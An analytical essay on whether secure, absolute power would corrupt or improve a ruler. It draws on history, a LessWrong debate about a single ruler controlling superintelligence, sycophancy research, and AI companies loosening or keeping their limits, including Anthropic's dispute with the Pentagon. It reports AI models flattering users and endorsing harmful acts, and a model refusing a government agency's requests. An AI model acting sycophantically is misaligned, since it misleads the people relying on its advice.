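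By the same figures, most presidents did not try to stay in office. Some were probably content to leave, and others may have known they would fail. Smith (2023) finds that governments become more or less accountable depending on whether the public or the elite threatens them more. Bueno de Mesquita argues that leaders share power more widely only when they cannot afford to fight off or buy off a threat, and revenue from oil or copper makes both easier to afford.

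Autocrats who survive the dangerous early period can last a long time. In the 2001 study, nearly half of democratic leaders had left office within about a year, compared with about a third of autocrats. A quarter of autocrats stayed for more than eight years, but almost no democratic leaders did. *Building Blocks of Politics* cites a conversation with Bueno de Mesquita about a newer paper, then under review, which found that leaders spend less on public goods and face a lower risk of a coup or revolution the longer they stay. He attributes this to leaders gradually learning whom they can trust. A ruler could therefore govern worse each year without becoming a worse person, because fewer people could threaten him.

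### People who gave power up

George Washington gave up power twice, resigning as commander of the American army in 1783 and declining to seek a third term as president in 1796. His character mattered, since earlier in 1783 he had talked unpaid officers out of defying Congress. He also had limited means of becoming a dictator, because his soldiers wanted to go home, Congress had almost no money, and the states had their own militias. He could probably have won a third term in 1796, but it would not have given him the powers of a king.

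Washington also held nearly absolute power over the people he enslaved, and he kept it until he died. In 1796, the year he announced his retirement, a woman named Ona Judge escaped from his household, and he tried repeatedly to get her back. His will freed the people he owned, but only after his wife's death. Like Leopold, he treated people who had rights against him very differently from people who had none.

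Nelson Mandela became president of South Africa in 1994 and left after one term, although the constitution allowed two. In 1995 the Constitutional Court struck down decrees he had issued, and he publicly accepted the ruling. He could have fought it, so this is good evidence of character. But he was 80 when he retired, and he never had the chance to rule without checks, because his party had a strong tradition of collective leadership and white South Africans still dominated the army and the economy when he took office.

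South Africa had also given up its nuclear weapons just before this transition, for reasons that may have had little to do with benevolence. The white minority government had secretly built six atomic bombs. President F. W. de Klerk ordered them destroyed and revealed in 1993 that they had existed. Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola and the Cold War was ending, so the bombs had lost much of their purpose, and they stood in the way of better relations with other countries. De Klerk's government may also have wanted to keep them from its successor.

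### The American nuclear monopoly

The closest historical parallel to a single country with decisive technology is the United States between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had atomic bombs. It used them on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, so its restraint began only after the war.

In June 1946 the American envoy Bernard Baruch offered the United Nations a plan to end the American monopoly on atomic bombs. An international authority would own or control dangerous nuclear activities everywhere, from uranium mines to reactors. It would inspect countries for violations, and no state could veto punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. Each side asked the other to take the first risk, and the plan failed. The United States tested two more bombs that July. In August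 it passed a law that cut off nuclear cooperation with Britain, despite wartime promises to continue it.

Some people wanted to use the American nuclear monopoly while it lasted. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, later a leading campaigner for nuclear disarmament, argued that the United States should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of nuclear weapons. He hoped this would save humanity from a worse war later, which is the kind of reasoning that Acton feared.

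President Truman did not follow this advice. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, he supplied the city by air. He also sent bombers to Britain as a warning, although those planes could not carry atomic bombs. His government rejected preventive war, and in 1950 the air force suspended General Orvil Anderson after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet nuclear sites in a week. Truman's moral objections and civilian control of the military both helped prevent an attack.

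American weakness may have mattered just as much. The United States had only nine atomic bombs in 1946 and 13 in 1947, and a trained team needed about two days to assemble one. An attack with these bombs would have killed enormous numbers of people without defeating the Soviet army, which could have overrun much of Western Europe. The American stockpile grew quickly in the 1950s and no preventive war followed, which is some evidence of real restraint. But by then the Soviet Union could strike back at America's allies.

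### What would be different with advanced AI

In these cases, limits worked best when they existed before a leader wanted to break them and when someone he did not control could enforce them. That lesson should also apply to an AI company or a government, as should the warning from the two Congos and Washington's household. A democracy with advanced AI might treat its own voters well and still abuse foreigners, who could neither vote against it nor resist it.

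The American nuclear monopoly offers only limited reassurance about advanced AI. Atomic bombs could destroy cities but were no use for governing them, collecting taxes or running a police force. Advanced AI could do such work and would also earn money, so its owners would have reasons to use it every day. The American monopoly also lasted only four years, while a lead in AI might be shorter or might keep growing.

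All these rulers depended on others who could refuse them. Leopold needed officers to collect his rubber and other governments to recognise his claim, Mugabe needed his generals, and Truman needed crews to fly the bombers. That dependence did not always make rulers kinder, because supporters often shared in the profits or feared punishment. If advanced AI removed the need for such people, the ruler would have nobody left to satisfy, and selectorate theory would no longer predict much about him.

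## Would secure, absolute power make a ruler better or worse?

Herd (2026), in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, argues that a ruler would probably be kinder than past rulers if advanced AI meant he no longer needed helpers or feared rivals. ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is AI far more capable than any human. The essay appeared on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long debated the dangers of AI.

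Seth Herd wrote it after a debate with another LessWrong writer, cousin_it. The two had disagreed in comment threads and decided to write opposing statements. They privately exchanged drafts and revised them to meet each other's arguments, for about ten rounds over roughly a month. They then published the final statements together, still in disagreement. Each writer could repair his weak points before publication, but neither gained new evidence from the process. Herd says that he found almost no earlier close analysis of the subject and that his own guesses are unreliable.

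### Herd's argument

Herd first explains why past rulers did so much harm. Many were afraid, because a king who lost his throne might see his family tortured and killed. Others were greedy or short of money. Russian nobles, for example, seem to have exploited their serfs most when they faced ruin, though Herd admits that everything he knows about serfdom comes from asking AI models. Rulers also acted on bad information. A Soviet regional party chief assured Nikita Khrushchev that he could triple meat production, then had so many animals slaughtered that he crippled production for years afterward. Herd thinks famines caused by mismanagement killed at least ten times as many people as malice did.

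A ruler with an obedient superintelligence and no rivals would have none of these problems. Nobody could overthrow him, he would not need anyone's labour, and his AI could tell him the truth. He could make all his subjects rich with a single order and hardly notice the cost.

Such a ruler would still have to want to help. Herd believes that the vast majority of people wish others more good than ill, and that most powerful people do too, though they are probably somewhat worse than average. He also thinks that character depends heavily on circumstances, so that danger and competition make people harsher while safety makes them kinder. He concludes that "secure power probably purifies", because a ruler with centuries to reflect, an honest adviser and critics he had no reason to fear would tend to improve. On this view, power corrupted past rulers because they had to fight to keep it.

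Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome under one such ruler at 90–99%, and the chance that the power would go to a truly horrible person at 1–10%. Neither estimate comes from data, and he says his uncertainty is large. Together, the ranges leave almost no room for a ruler who is neither good nor horrible, although Herd's own list of dangers includes a ruler who erases cultures or stops moral progress. Even by his estimates, the chance of a tyrant whom nobody could remove could be as high as one in ten. He accepts this and calls the scenario at most the best of several bad options.

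### cousin_it's reply

cousin_it argues that people with less power to resist have usually had worse treatment, even from the same man. His main example is Leopold II, who treated Belgians far better than the Congolese. He also imagines a department head who is ruder to a junior clerk than to a senior one.

A ruler who did not need people's work would have no reason to exploit them, but he might get rid of them. cousin_it points out that the early United States did not need Native Americans for anything, and this did not protect them. Herd replies that settlers wanted their land, whereas a superintelligence could provide its owner with plenty without robbing anyone. cousin_it responds that even a ruler rich enough to easily spare territory for his favourite creatures might not favour existing humans. He could create new beings that he liked better, or keep some people and discard the rest.

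A ruler who sincerely wanted to do good, and was neither cruel nor corrupt, could also impose his own idea of good if he was sure he was right. cousin_it suggests that he might put gay people through conversion therapy or try, as the Soviet Union did, to create a new kind of person. Acton had the same fear about people who persecute others for a good cause.

Herd hopes that a wise AI would talk him out of it. cousin_it expects rulers to choose an AI that agrees with them, as many have done with human advisers, and then to become gradually detached, so that other people seem less important or less real to them.

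cousin_it overstates his case when he says that abuse depends mostly on the size of the gap in power. Parents have almost total power over their babies, and most treat them well. But parents usually love their own children, and they live among relatives, neighbours and courts who may step in if they don't. Herd's ruler would have no such neighbours.

### Would he feel safe?

Herd's argument requires a ruler who both is safe and feels safe. By 1937 Stalin had defeated every serious rival in his party, yet over the next two years he had much of the Red Army's high command shot. Herd could fairly answer that army officers were still able to overthrow Stalin. But a ruler guarded by AI might still fear that his AI systems were secretly loyal to someone else, or that another country was catching up. Asking his AI whether he was safe would reassure him only if he trusted its answer.

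He would also have to win power first. Herd accepts that the competition for power favours bad people and makes them worse, so the ruler would begin his centuries of reflection just after the experience most likely to have damaged him. By then he might have jailed or killed opponents, which would give him reason to fear a free public. He might also have ordered his AI never to let certain people near power. Herd expects such early decisions to be temporary because few people would want to bind themselves forever, but a ruler who feared punishment for what he did to gain power might want to.

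Security has another effect, which Herd discusses less. *AI, centralization, and the One Ring* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) compares a single dominant AI project to the ring in Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, which wise characters refuse to take for fear of what it would do to them. Cotton-Barratt thinks power corrupts mainly by insulating people from social pressure. Others reward us for behaving well and punish us for behaving badly, and over time this shapes what we want. A very powerful person escapes much of this pressure. People also hide bad news from him, and he may have learned to excuse what he did to gain power.

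Herd thinks that fear makes people behave worse, while Cotton-Barratt thinks that they behave better when they depend on others. Secure power would end both the fear and the dependence, so whether it improves a ruler depends on which has the stronger effect. The money games offer a little evidence for Cotton-Barratt, since many leaders took more when their options grew, although they had no rivals to fear. But those leaders wanted the money, whereas Herd's ruler could already have anything money can buy.

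### Is a little kindness enough?

If AI made the world rich enough, even a very selfish ruler could make everyone rich. The world's income is about $100 trillion a year. If AI multiplied it by a thousand and the ruler divided just 1% of the total among eight billion people, each would receive $125,000 a year.

But this assumes the ruler would only give to people. In an earlier LessWrong discussion, cousin_it pointed out that powerful people also have some urge to dominate others, and that enough power makes that urge easy to satisfy too. A ruler might leave most people in comfort and still keep a few million under the control of someone cruel.

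A commenter on Herd's essay called the argument wishful thinking. The commenter wrote that most bad people hurt others for a small profit or pleasure, but not when doing so would greatly harm themselves, and that showing past rulers had such motives does not make those rulers any less bad. Herd replied that profit would no longer be a motive, because a superintelligence could produce whatever its owner wanted.

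That is a good answer where the motive is money. It is much weaker where the ruler wants something only other people can give him, such as admiration, obedience or converts to his religion. In another exchange, Herd suggested that a ruler could have his AI make everybody think highly of him, and that this need not be very harmful in itself. He is harsher in his essay, where he says that mind control for the sake of adulation seems intuitively evil and would require an unusual ruler. Many people would consider it one of the worst things a ruler could do to them, even if they were rich and felt happy afterwards.

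Present-day societies provide some evidence for both sides. Another LessWrong writer observes that governments keep welfare recipients and prisoners alive despite presumably not needing them, which suggests that people can survive without being useful. But many of those who depend on the state can vote, and most have relatives who can. cousin_it argues that the homelessness rich countries could easily prevent sets an upper limit on how good people are by nature.

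### Would an AI adviser contradict its owner?

Whether the ruler improves depends heavily on his AI adviser. Herd accepts that current AI is very prone to flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, but expects the problem to shrink as AI improves. An AI that could not tell truth from flattery would be a poor strategist and inventor, so he thinks a superintelligence would flatter its owner only if the owner asked it to. The owner would then remember asking, which should make it harder for him to fool himself.

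The best-known measurements of AI sycophancy come from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* in March 2026. According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, the researchers tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The models also approved of 47% of 6,560 descriptions of potentially harmful acts, such as lying or forging a signature.

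One person asked whether it was acceptable to hang rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's reply praised the person's intention to clean up and called it unfortunate that the park had not provided bins.

Across the tests, the models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did, according to The Decoder. Lee (2026), in the Korean blog post *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, argues that this should be 49 percentage points. Human advisers approved in 39% of cases, so on Lee's reading the models approved in about 88%.

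Cheng and colleagues then studied how flattering AI affected 2,405 people. Some read imaginary conflicts, while others discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds. Those who got the flattering version were surer that they were right and less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. The flattering AI was less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or how things might look to them. Participants still trusted it more, rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again. One of the researchers told reporters that giving the same advice in a more neutral tone made no difference, according to ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*.

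These participants were quarrelling with friends and relatives, not governing countries, and companies have released newer models since. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* describes an informal test of a more recent ChatGPT with five kinds of prompt. The journalist found that it often disagreed with her but still tended to favour her view. It partly agreed when she said that social media had made people happier, but when she said in a new conversation that social media had made people lonelier, it answered "Broadly, yes". The test was too small to prove much, but it suggests that ChatGPT still flatters users, though less than before.

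Making an AI more capable may not stop it from telling its owner what they want to hear, either. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites an early study in which larger models repeated a user's preferred answer more often than smaller ones did. Herd's point about strategy and invention shows only that a superintelligence would know the truth, and whether it told its owner would depend on how its makers had trained it.

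Flattery about moral questions is also harder to expose than flattery about facts. An adviser who exaggerates an army's strength will be found out when the army loses. But if an adviser tells a ruler that he was right to jail a critic, later events may never prove the advice wrong, particularly if the critic's friends are afraid to speak.

The owner might not have to ask for flattery explicitly. *Pander Score* (2026), a paper on measuring sycophancy, cites an article in *Nature* whose title reports that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. A ruler might ask for a friendlier adviser and never realise what else had changed. Herd concedes that leaders tend to gather flatterers and avoid people who raise painful subjects, and that this could lead them to order their AI to flatter them. This weakens his case a good deal, because the rulers who most need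 an honest adviser would be the most likely to get rid of one.

### Would he ever reconsider?

Herd claims that a new ruler would probably acquire good values over decades or centuries, even if he lacked them at first. He expects most people who reflected for long enough to end up wanting others to be free and happy, while keeping plenty of resources for their own projects. He finds it hard to imagine that a man who could have anything would choose a dull or cruel future and never change his mind.

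One commenter thought Herd was assuming that other people's minds are like his own, when many people care much less than he does about making their beliefs consistent. The commenter also thought that comfort makes people complacent. People often examine their lives because something has gone wrong and they can no longer distract themselves, and a superintelligence could supply endless distractions. As an extreme case, the commenter imagined giving such an AI to a three-year-old whose mind would mature only if he asked for that. The child would probably not grow into the best version of himself.

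A long reign supports Herd's view only if nothing irreversible happens first. Suppose that each day there is a one in 10,000 chance that the ruler asks his AI to help him become a better person. Over a century, the chance that he asks at least once is about 97%. But he might first ask it to do something else, such as remove his doubts or fix his present beliefs permanently. If that request is equally likely each day, the chance that the good request comes first is only one in two. If it is ten times as likely, the chance falls to one in 11. Nobody knows the real probabilities, so even a very long reign doesn't guarantee a good result.

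The AI would also influence where his reflection led. The same commenter pointed out that it might encourage him to look for contradictions in his beliefs, or might tell him truthfully that he would feel happier if he studied Confucianism or Christianity. Both could be honest advice but produce very different rulers. Whoever had trained the AI would then hold much of the power.

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* gives another reason to doubt that one person's reflection would be enough. It estimates that between 10,000 and a million people should share power if the aim is a future close to the best possible. The reasoning depends on rare altruists, whom the essay calls "bodhisattvas" after the Buddhist ideal of compassion. If one person in 10,000 would use vast resources to help others, a ruler picked at random would almost certainly not be one of them, but a group of 100,000 would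 contain about ten. Most of the others would care little about what happened in distant galaxies, which would leave plenty of resources for the altruists.

This fails if many powerholders have equally vast ambitions that clash with the altruists' aims. The estimate also assumes that powerholders differ from one another as much as randomly chosen people do, but a circle of AI executives and officials would differ less. A near-best future is also a much higher standard than Herd's "good" one, since a mildly kind ruler might keep everyone comfortable and still waste most of what humanity could have achieved.

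### Power that nobody can take back

Cotton-Barratt also thinks that building a project able to take over the world is wrong, whatever its owners do afterwards. Such a project would suddenly leave every other country, organisation and person powerless. Cotton-Barratt compares living under it to slavery under a kind master, where the slave may have an easy life but only as long as the master allows it. The comparison draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere with them at will.

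Cotton-Barratt considers some ways of gaining influence legitimate, such as persuading people to share your values or getting rich by selling them things they want. He thinks an international coalition would be better than a single company or country, but would still lack legitimacy without the consent of ordinary citizens, which would be hard to get if AI advanced very quickly. He treats illegitimacy as a reason not to take such power, though not always a decisive one. He adds that his essay is deliberately one-sided and that a single project might still turn out to be inevitable or the best option available.

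One commenter on the essay replied that centralised power is not the real problem. The commenter thought good institutions should have a lot of power and bad ones little, but that nobody knows how to build an institution that reliably stays good, and people disagree about what "good" means. This reply partly supports Cotton-Barratt, because if people disagree about what is good, one person's sincere belief that he is serving humanity is a poor reason for everybody else to accept his rule.

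The objection also applies to the security that Herd relies on. A ruler is completely safe only if nobody can remove him, so the security that calms his fears also leaves his subjects without a remedy. Emergency power taken to prevent a catastrophe would be easier to justify if its holder could be made to return it. But he would then have to worry about losing it, so he would not be the ruler Herd describes.

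### Where the two writers agree

Herd defends a single ruler mainly because he thinks it would be worse if most people had AI that could invent new weapons and build still better AI. If they did, the world would need a defence against every kind of attack, and the most ruthless person might gain a decisive advantage by striking first. Preventing this would take constant surveillance of workshops and computers everywhere, which would again give a few people enormous power. cousin_it replies that defences would improve too. Someone else's AI could find a cure for a home-made virus, and police drones could shoot down an assassin's drone.

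Despite this, Herd came to think they had been making different points more than contradicting each other. cousin_it mainly warned against giving a small elite control of AI, while Herd warned against giving everyone an AI capable of taking over the world. Both would prefer that nobody build a superintelligence yet, or that its builders make it act on human morality instead of one person's orders. Herd would welcome a slowdown or a pause. He also thinks a small group would be safer than one person, because its members could restrain the worst among them. He thinks a group under democratic direction would be better still.

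He doubts the world will get any of these. He guesses that the sitting American president will probably end up in control, so his essay recommends putting a lot of effort into the 2028 election.

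## Have AI companies and democracies kept to their own limits?

Nobody yet holds the kind of power that Herd and cousin_it disagreed about. But AI companies and democratic governments already have a lot of power, and many have set limits on how they will use it. How they acted when those limits became inconvenient is some evidence of how they would treat stronger limits later.

A company's leaders may drop a limit because power has made them care less about other people, but they may also do so because they fear losing to a rival, have sincerely changed their minds, or are deferring to an elected government's lawful request. Dropping a limit therefore does not prove corruption. These motives can overlap, and outsiders rarely see them directly. Useful evidence includes when the change came, who gained from it, and what the company did when keeping a promise was against its interests.

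### OpenAI

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Its founders, including Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that it would develop AI to benefit "humanity as a whole", without needing to make money for investors.

By 2017 OpenAI's founders believed they needed far more money than donors would give, and they discussed setting up a for-profit company. They fell out over who would run it. That September Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman, partly on Brockman's behalf, that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, would create one. Sutskever shared that fear, but he told Musk that the proposed structure would let Musk become a dictator himself if he chose. He also asked Altman why the CEO title mattered so much to him. Musk replied that he had had enough and left the following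 year.

These emails are unusually good evidence because nobody wrote them for the public. They show that the founders worried about concentration of power when they had very little power themselves, and that they saw the danger more easily in someone else.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary under the non-profit's board and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. Anything above that would go to the non-profit.

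The board used its power in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left. A law firm's review later concluded that his conduct had not required his removal, so the board may have been wrong. Even so, the board's legal right to dismiss him gave it little power once the employees and investors, the nearest thing he had to a winning coalition, took his side.

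In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the non-profit's control, arguing that it needed to raise money on normal terms. Critics, including former employees, said that investors' interests would outweigh the mission. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities there, OpenAI said the non-profit would keep control. The company restructured that October. The non-profit still appoints the company's board, but it received a stake of only about 26%, and the cap on returns was removed. The two boards had almost the same members when the restructuring took effect.

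Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of stealing a charity. On 18 May 2026, a jury took about 90 minutes to decide that he had sued too late (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*), and the judge agreed. California allows three years for a claim about a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment (Tom's Hardware, *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). Because the claims were too late, the jury did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its mission. OpenAI's lawyers had argued that the mission was unchanged, and that Musk himself had pushed for a for-profit company and left when he could not control it. Musk said he would appeal, but had not done so by October. His remaining claims, mainly about competition, had gone to mediation by then.

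The need for money explains much of this history. The founders were already planning a for-profit company in 2017, when OpenAI had no product and little influence, so it is hard to blame power for that plan. Competition and personal gain are harder to separate in the later changes, because the deals that paid for computers also made some insiders very rich. Deference to government does not explain the loosening, since elected officials pushed OpenAI to keep more of its original structure. Musk's record is no better. His company xAI began in 2023 as a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a public purpose alongside profit, and gave up that status the next year.

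### Google

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. Google let the contract lapse and published principles in which it promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms".

Google removed both promises in February 2025. Hassabis and his colleague James Manyika explained the decision by saying that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should win. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Human Rights Watch objected that Google had abandoned clear red lines, and said the change showed why voluntary promises could not replace law.

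Hassabis and Manyika may well have meant what they wrote. After 2018, Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and many people who had opposed all military work changed their minds. That is a reasonable argument for dropping a ban on weapons. It does much less to explain dropping the promise not to assist surveillance that breaks international norms, because a company can defend a democracy without assisting such surveillance.

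Growing power is a weak explanation for the change, since Google was already one of the world's largest companies when it made the promises. Its employees, however, had lost influence. Their protest ended a contract in 2018, but in 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people after protests against its work for the Israeli government. The company could also gain defence business from the change, so commercial interest and sincere belief were both reasons to make it.

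### Anthropic's promise to pause

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they wanted to be more careful. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. It loosened the policy in a version from October 2024, which allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival had already passed a danger threshold without them.

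Under Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic no longer commits to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The newsletter *Transformer* called the change "the end of voluntary pauses". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, argued that it would help nobody for Anthropic to stop if others carried on.

Kaplan's argument has some force, because a pause by the most careful company could leave the least careful one in front. But Anthropic already had determined rivals in 2023, so it could have foreseen the problem when it made the promise. A commitment to pause that applies only when a company has a comfortable lead also gives little protection in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

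Competition had changed another of Anthropic's limits. The company ruled out Saudi money in 2024, but in July 2025 Amodei said in a leaked message to staff that it would seek investment from Gulf states, even though this would probably enrich dictators. He did not think Anthropic could refuse money that its rivals would accept. He regretted the decision but thought that a company could hardly run on the principle that no bad person should ever profit from its success.

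### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, wanted Amodei to give up two more limits when they met on the day version 3.0 took effect, but this time Anthropic refused.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept the two on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

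In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (the Department of Defense's new name for itself), Amodei (2026) gave different reasons for objecting to the use of AI in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance. He accepted that such weapons might one day be vital, but thought current AI was too unreliable to run them. He objected to mass surveillance on principle. Officials can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these records into a picture of anyone's life. Limiting AI to lawful uses would therefore not rule out mass surveillance.

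The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026). The Pentagon objected to letting a company decide. Thayer (2026) defends this position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump. He argues that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but that armed forces face dangerous uncertainty if a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. This is a serious argument, because voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic.

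Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it still refused, he would either declare it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger and the second implied it was essential.

Just over an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company was unhelpful during the transition. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Within days, agencies including the Treasury and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped using its products. On 3 March Hegseth formally named Anthropic a supply chain risk. The next morning Emil Michael, the official who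 had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him to say they were "very close" to an agreement.

### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to bring two cases. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. The law in her case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic might do so. She concluded that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public, which violated the First Amendment. She accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but found that it could not set out to cripple Anthropic.

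The federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. The law it applied covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or manipulate a system, and the majority held that it applies even without bad intent. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges accepted evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. They thought it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear a similar refusal in battle. The dissenting judge thought this law also required malicious intent.

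The evidence about refusals was thin. The agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the government to solve the problem. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical account of the ruling by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, warns that the ruling's reasoning could apply much more widely. For example, a cloud company that threatened to cut off service over unpaid bills might also count as a supply chain risk.

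The two courts also disagreed about motive. Lin found retaliation, while the appeals court found that Hegseth had reacted to the failed negotiations, not to Anthropic's public statements. If Lin is right, officials used a power meant for foreign saboteurs against a domestic critic, which is much closer to corruption than to a contract dispute. Trump's and Hegseth's posts attacked the company's politics and "arrogance", which supports her reading. But the posts also complained about the refused contract term, and a government could honestly believe that no supplier should set conditions on its army.

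On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from its own contracts, but Lin's order still blocks the wider ban.

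Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. It kept these two limits despite that cost and the opposition of an elected government, while rivals accepted the work. That counts against the idea that power or competition had already eroded all its principles. But the refusal also brought it admiration, and the cost was bearable. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November. It now has many more shareholders who may prefer that it avoid such fights.

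### Who controls the model

Michael's memo justifying the designation warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. The government later gave up the claim that the company had access to models already in use. Once Anthropic hands over a finished model, the company cannot alter it, shut it down or read what military users type. The ban on mass surveillance was only a contract term. Anthropic could not enforce it technically and might never have learned of a breach.

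Anthropic has more influence before it delivers a model, because it can train the model to refuse a task. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the appeals court thought such training could constrain military operations even if the company had no access after delivery. The Pentagon tests every new model before using it, so it would probably notice frequent refusals, though it could miss rare ones. Anthropic can also refuse to supply the next model.

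Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a "veto power" over military operations. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025 the company had expected the Pentagon to phone it in real time for permission to go beyond its limits. If so, the arrangement would have been poorly suited to a battlefield. Anthropic later said it had never believed a private company should take part in operational decisions. In practice it could not have stopped military operations, and the military reportedly kept using Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

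One company's refusal also does little to restrain a government that can buy elsewhere. Google, OpenAI and xAI already had Pentagon contracts, and OpenAI announced a new deal within hours of the ban. OpenAI said its agreement included safeguards. Amodei told his staff these were "safety theater", though he had just lost the business to a competitor and later apologised for the message. Whoever runs a copy of a current AI system therefore controls it, and a supplier's conditions matter only as long as the government needs that supplier. Putting the uses that worry Amodei off limits would require a law that forbids them.

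### American phone records

The law had not reliably limited surveillance before. In March 2013 a senator asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the National Security Agency (NSA) collected any type of data on millions of Americans. "No, sir," he replied, adding that it did not do so wittingly. Three months later newspapers published documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, showing that the agency was collecting records of nearly every American's phone calls. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. Another programme, PRISM, collected the messages of foreigners abroad from American internet companies, including messages they exchanged with Americans.

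A secret court had kept renewing the programme's legal approval after hearing only the government's side, even though one of its judges found in 2009 that the NSA had repeatedly broken the court's rules. Sania and colleagues use the term "symbolic safeguards" for forms of accountability that nobody meaningfully enforces. The court was more than a symbol, but it could not test the government's reading of the law when the people under surveillance did not know they had anything to challenge.

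Barack Obama is a useful example of a leader with apparently good intentions. As a candidate in 2007, he promised no more illegal wiretapping of citizens. As president, he continued to collect the phone records for more than four years and proposed ending the programme only after Snowden had exposed it. He may have honestly changed his mind after reading daily reports of terrorist threats, or he may have found secret powers less troubling once he held them himself.

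Once the phone programme was public, other checks could work. An official privacy board reported in January 2014 that it had found no terrorist threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to an investigation. A federal appeals court ruled the programme unlawful in May 2015. A month later, Congress ended bulk collection by the NSA and left the records with phone companies, which had to hand over those linked to particular targets. Even this narrower system produced 534 million call records in 2017 from only 40 targets, because it included the contacts of each target's contacts. The NSA shut the system down in 2019 after technical problems had given the agency records it had no right to see.

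Congress renewed the law behind PRISM in 2018 and 2024. A court opinion published in 2023 showed that FBI agents had misused the law's database to look up protesters and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Elections did not end the surveillance because presidents and legislators from both parties supported keeping the law. Fear of terrorism explains the original programmes better than love of power does, but the searches for donors and protesters show that officials may misuse a database once they have it.

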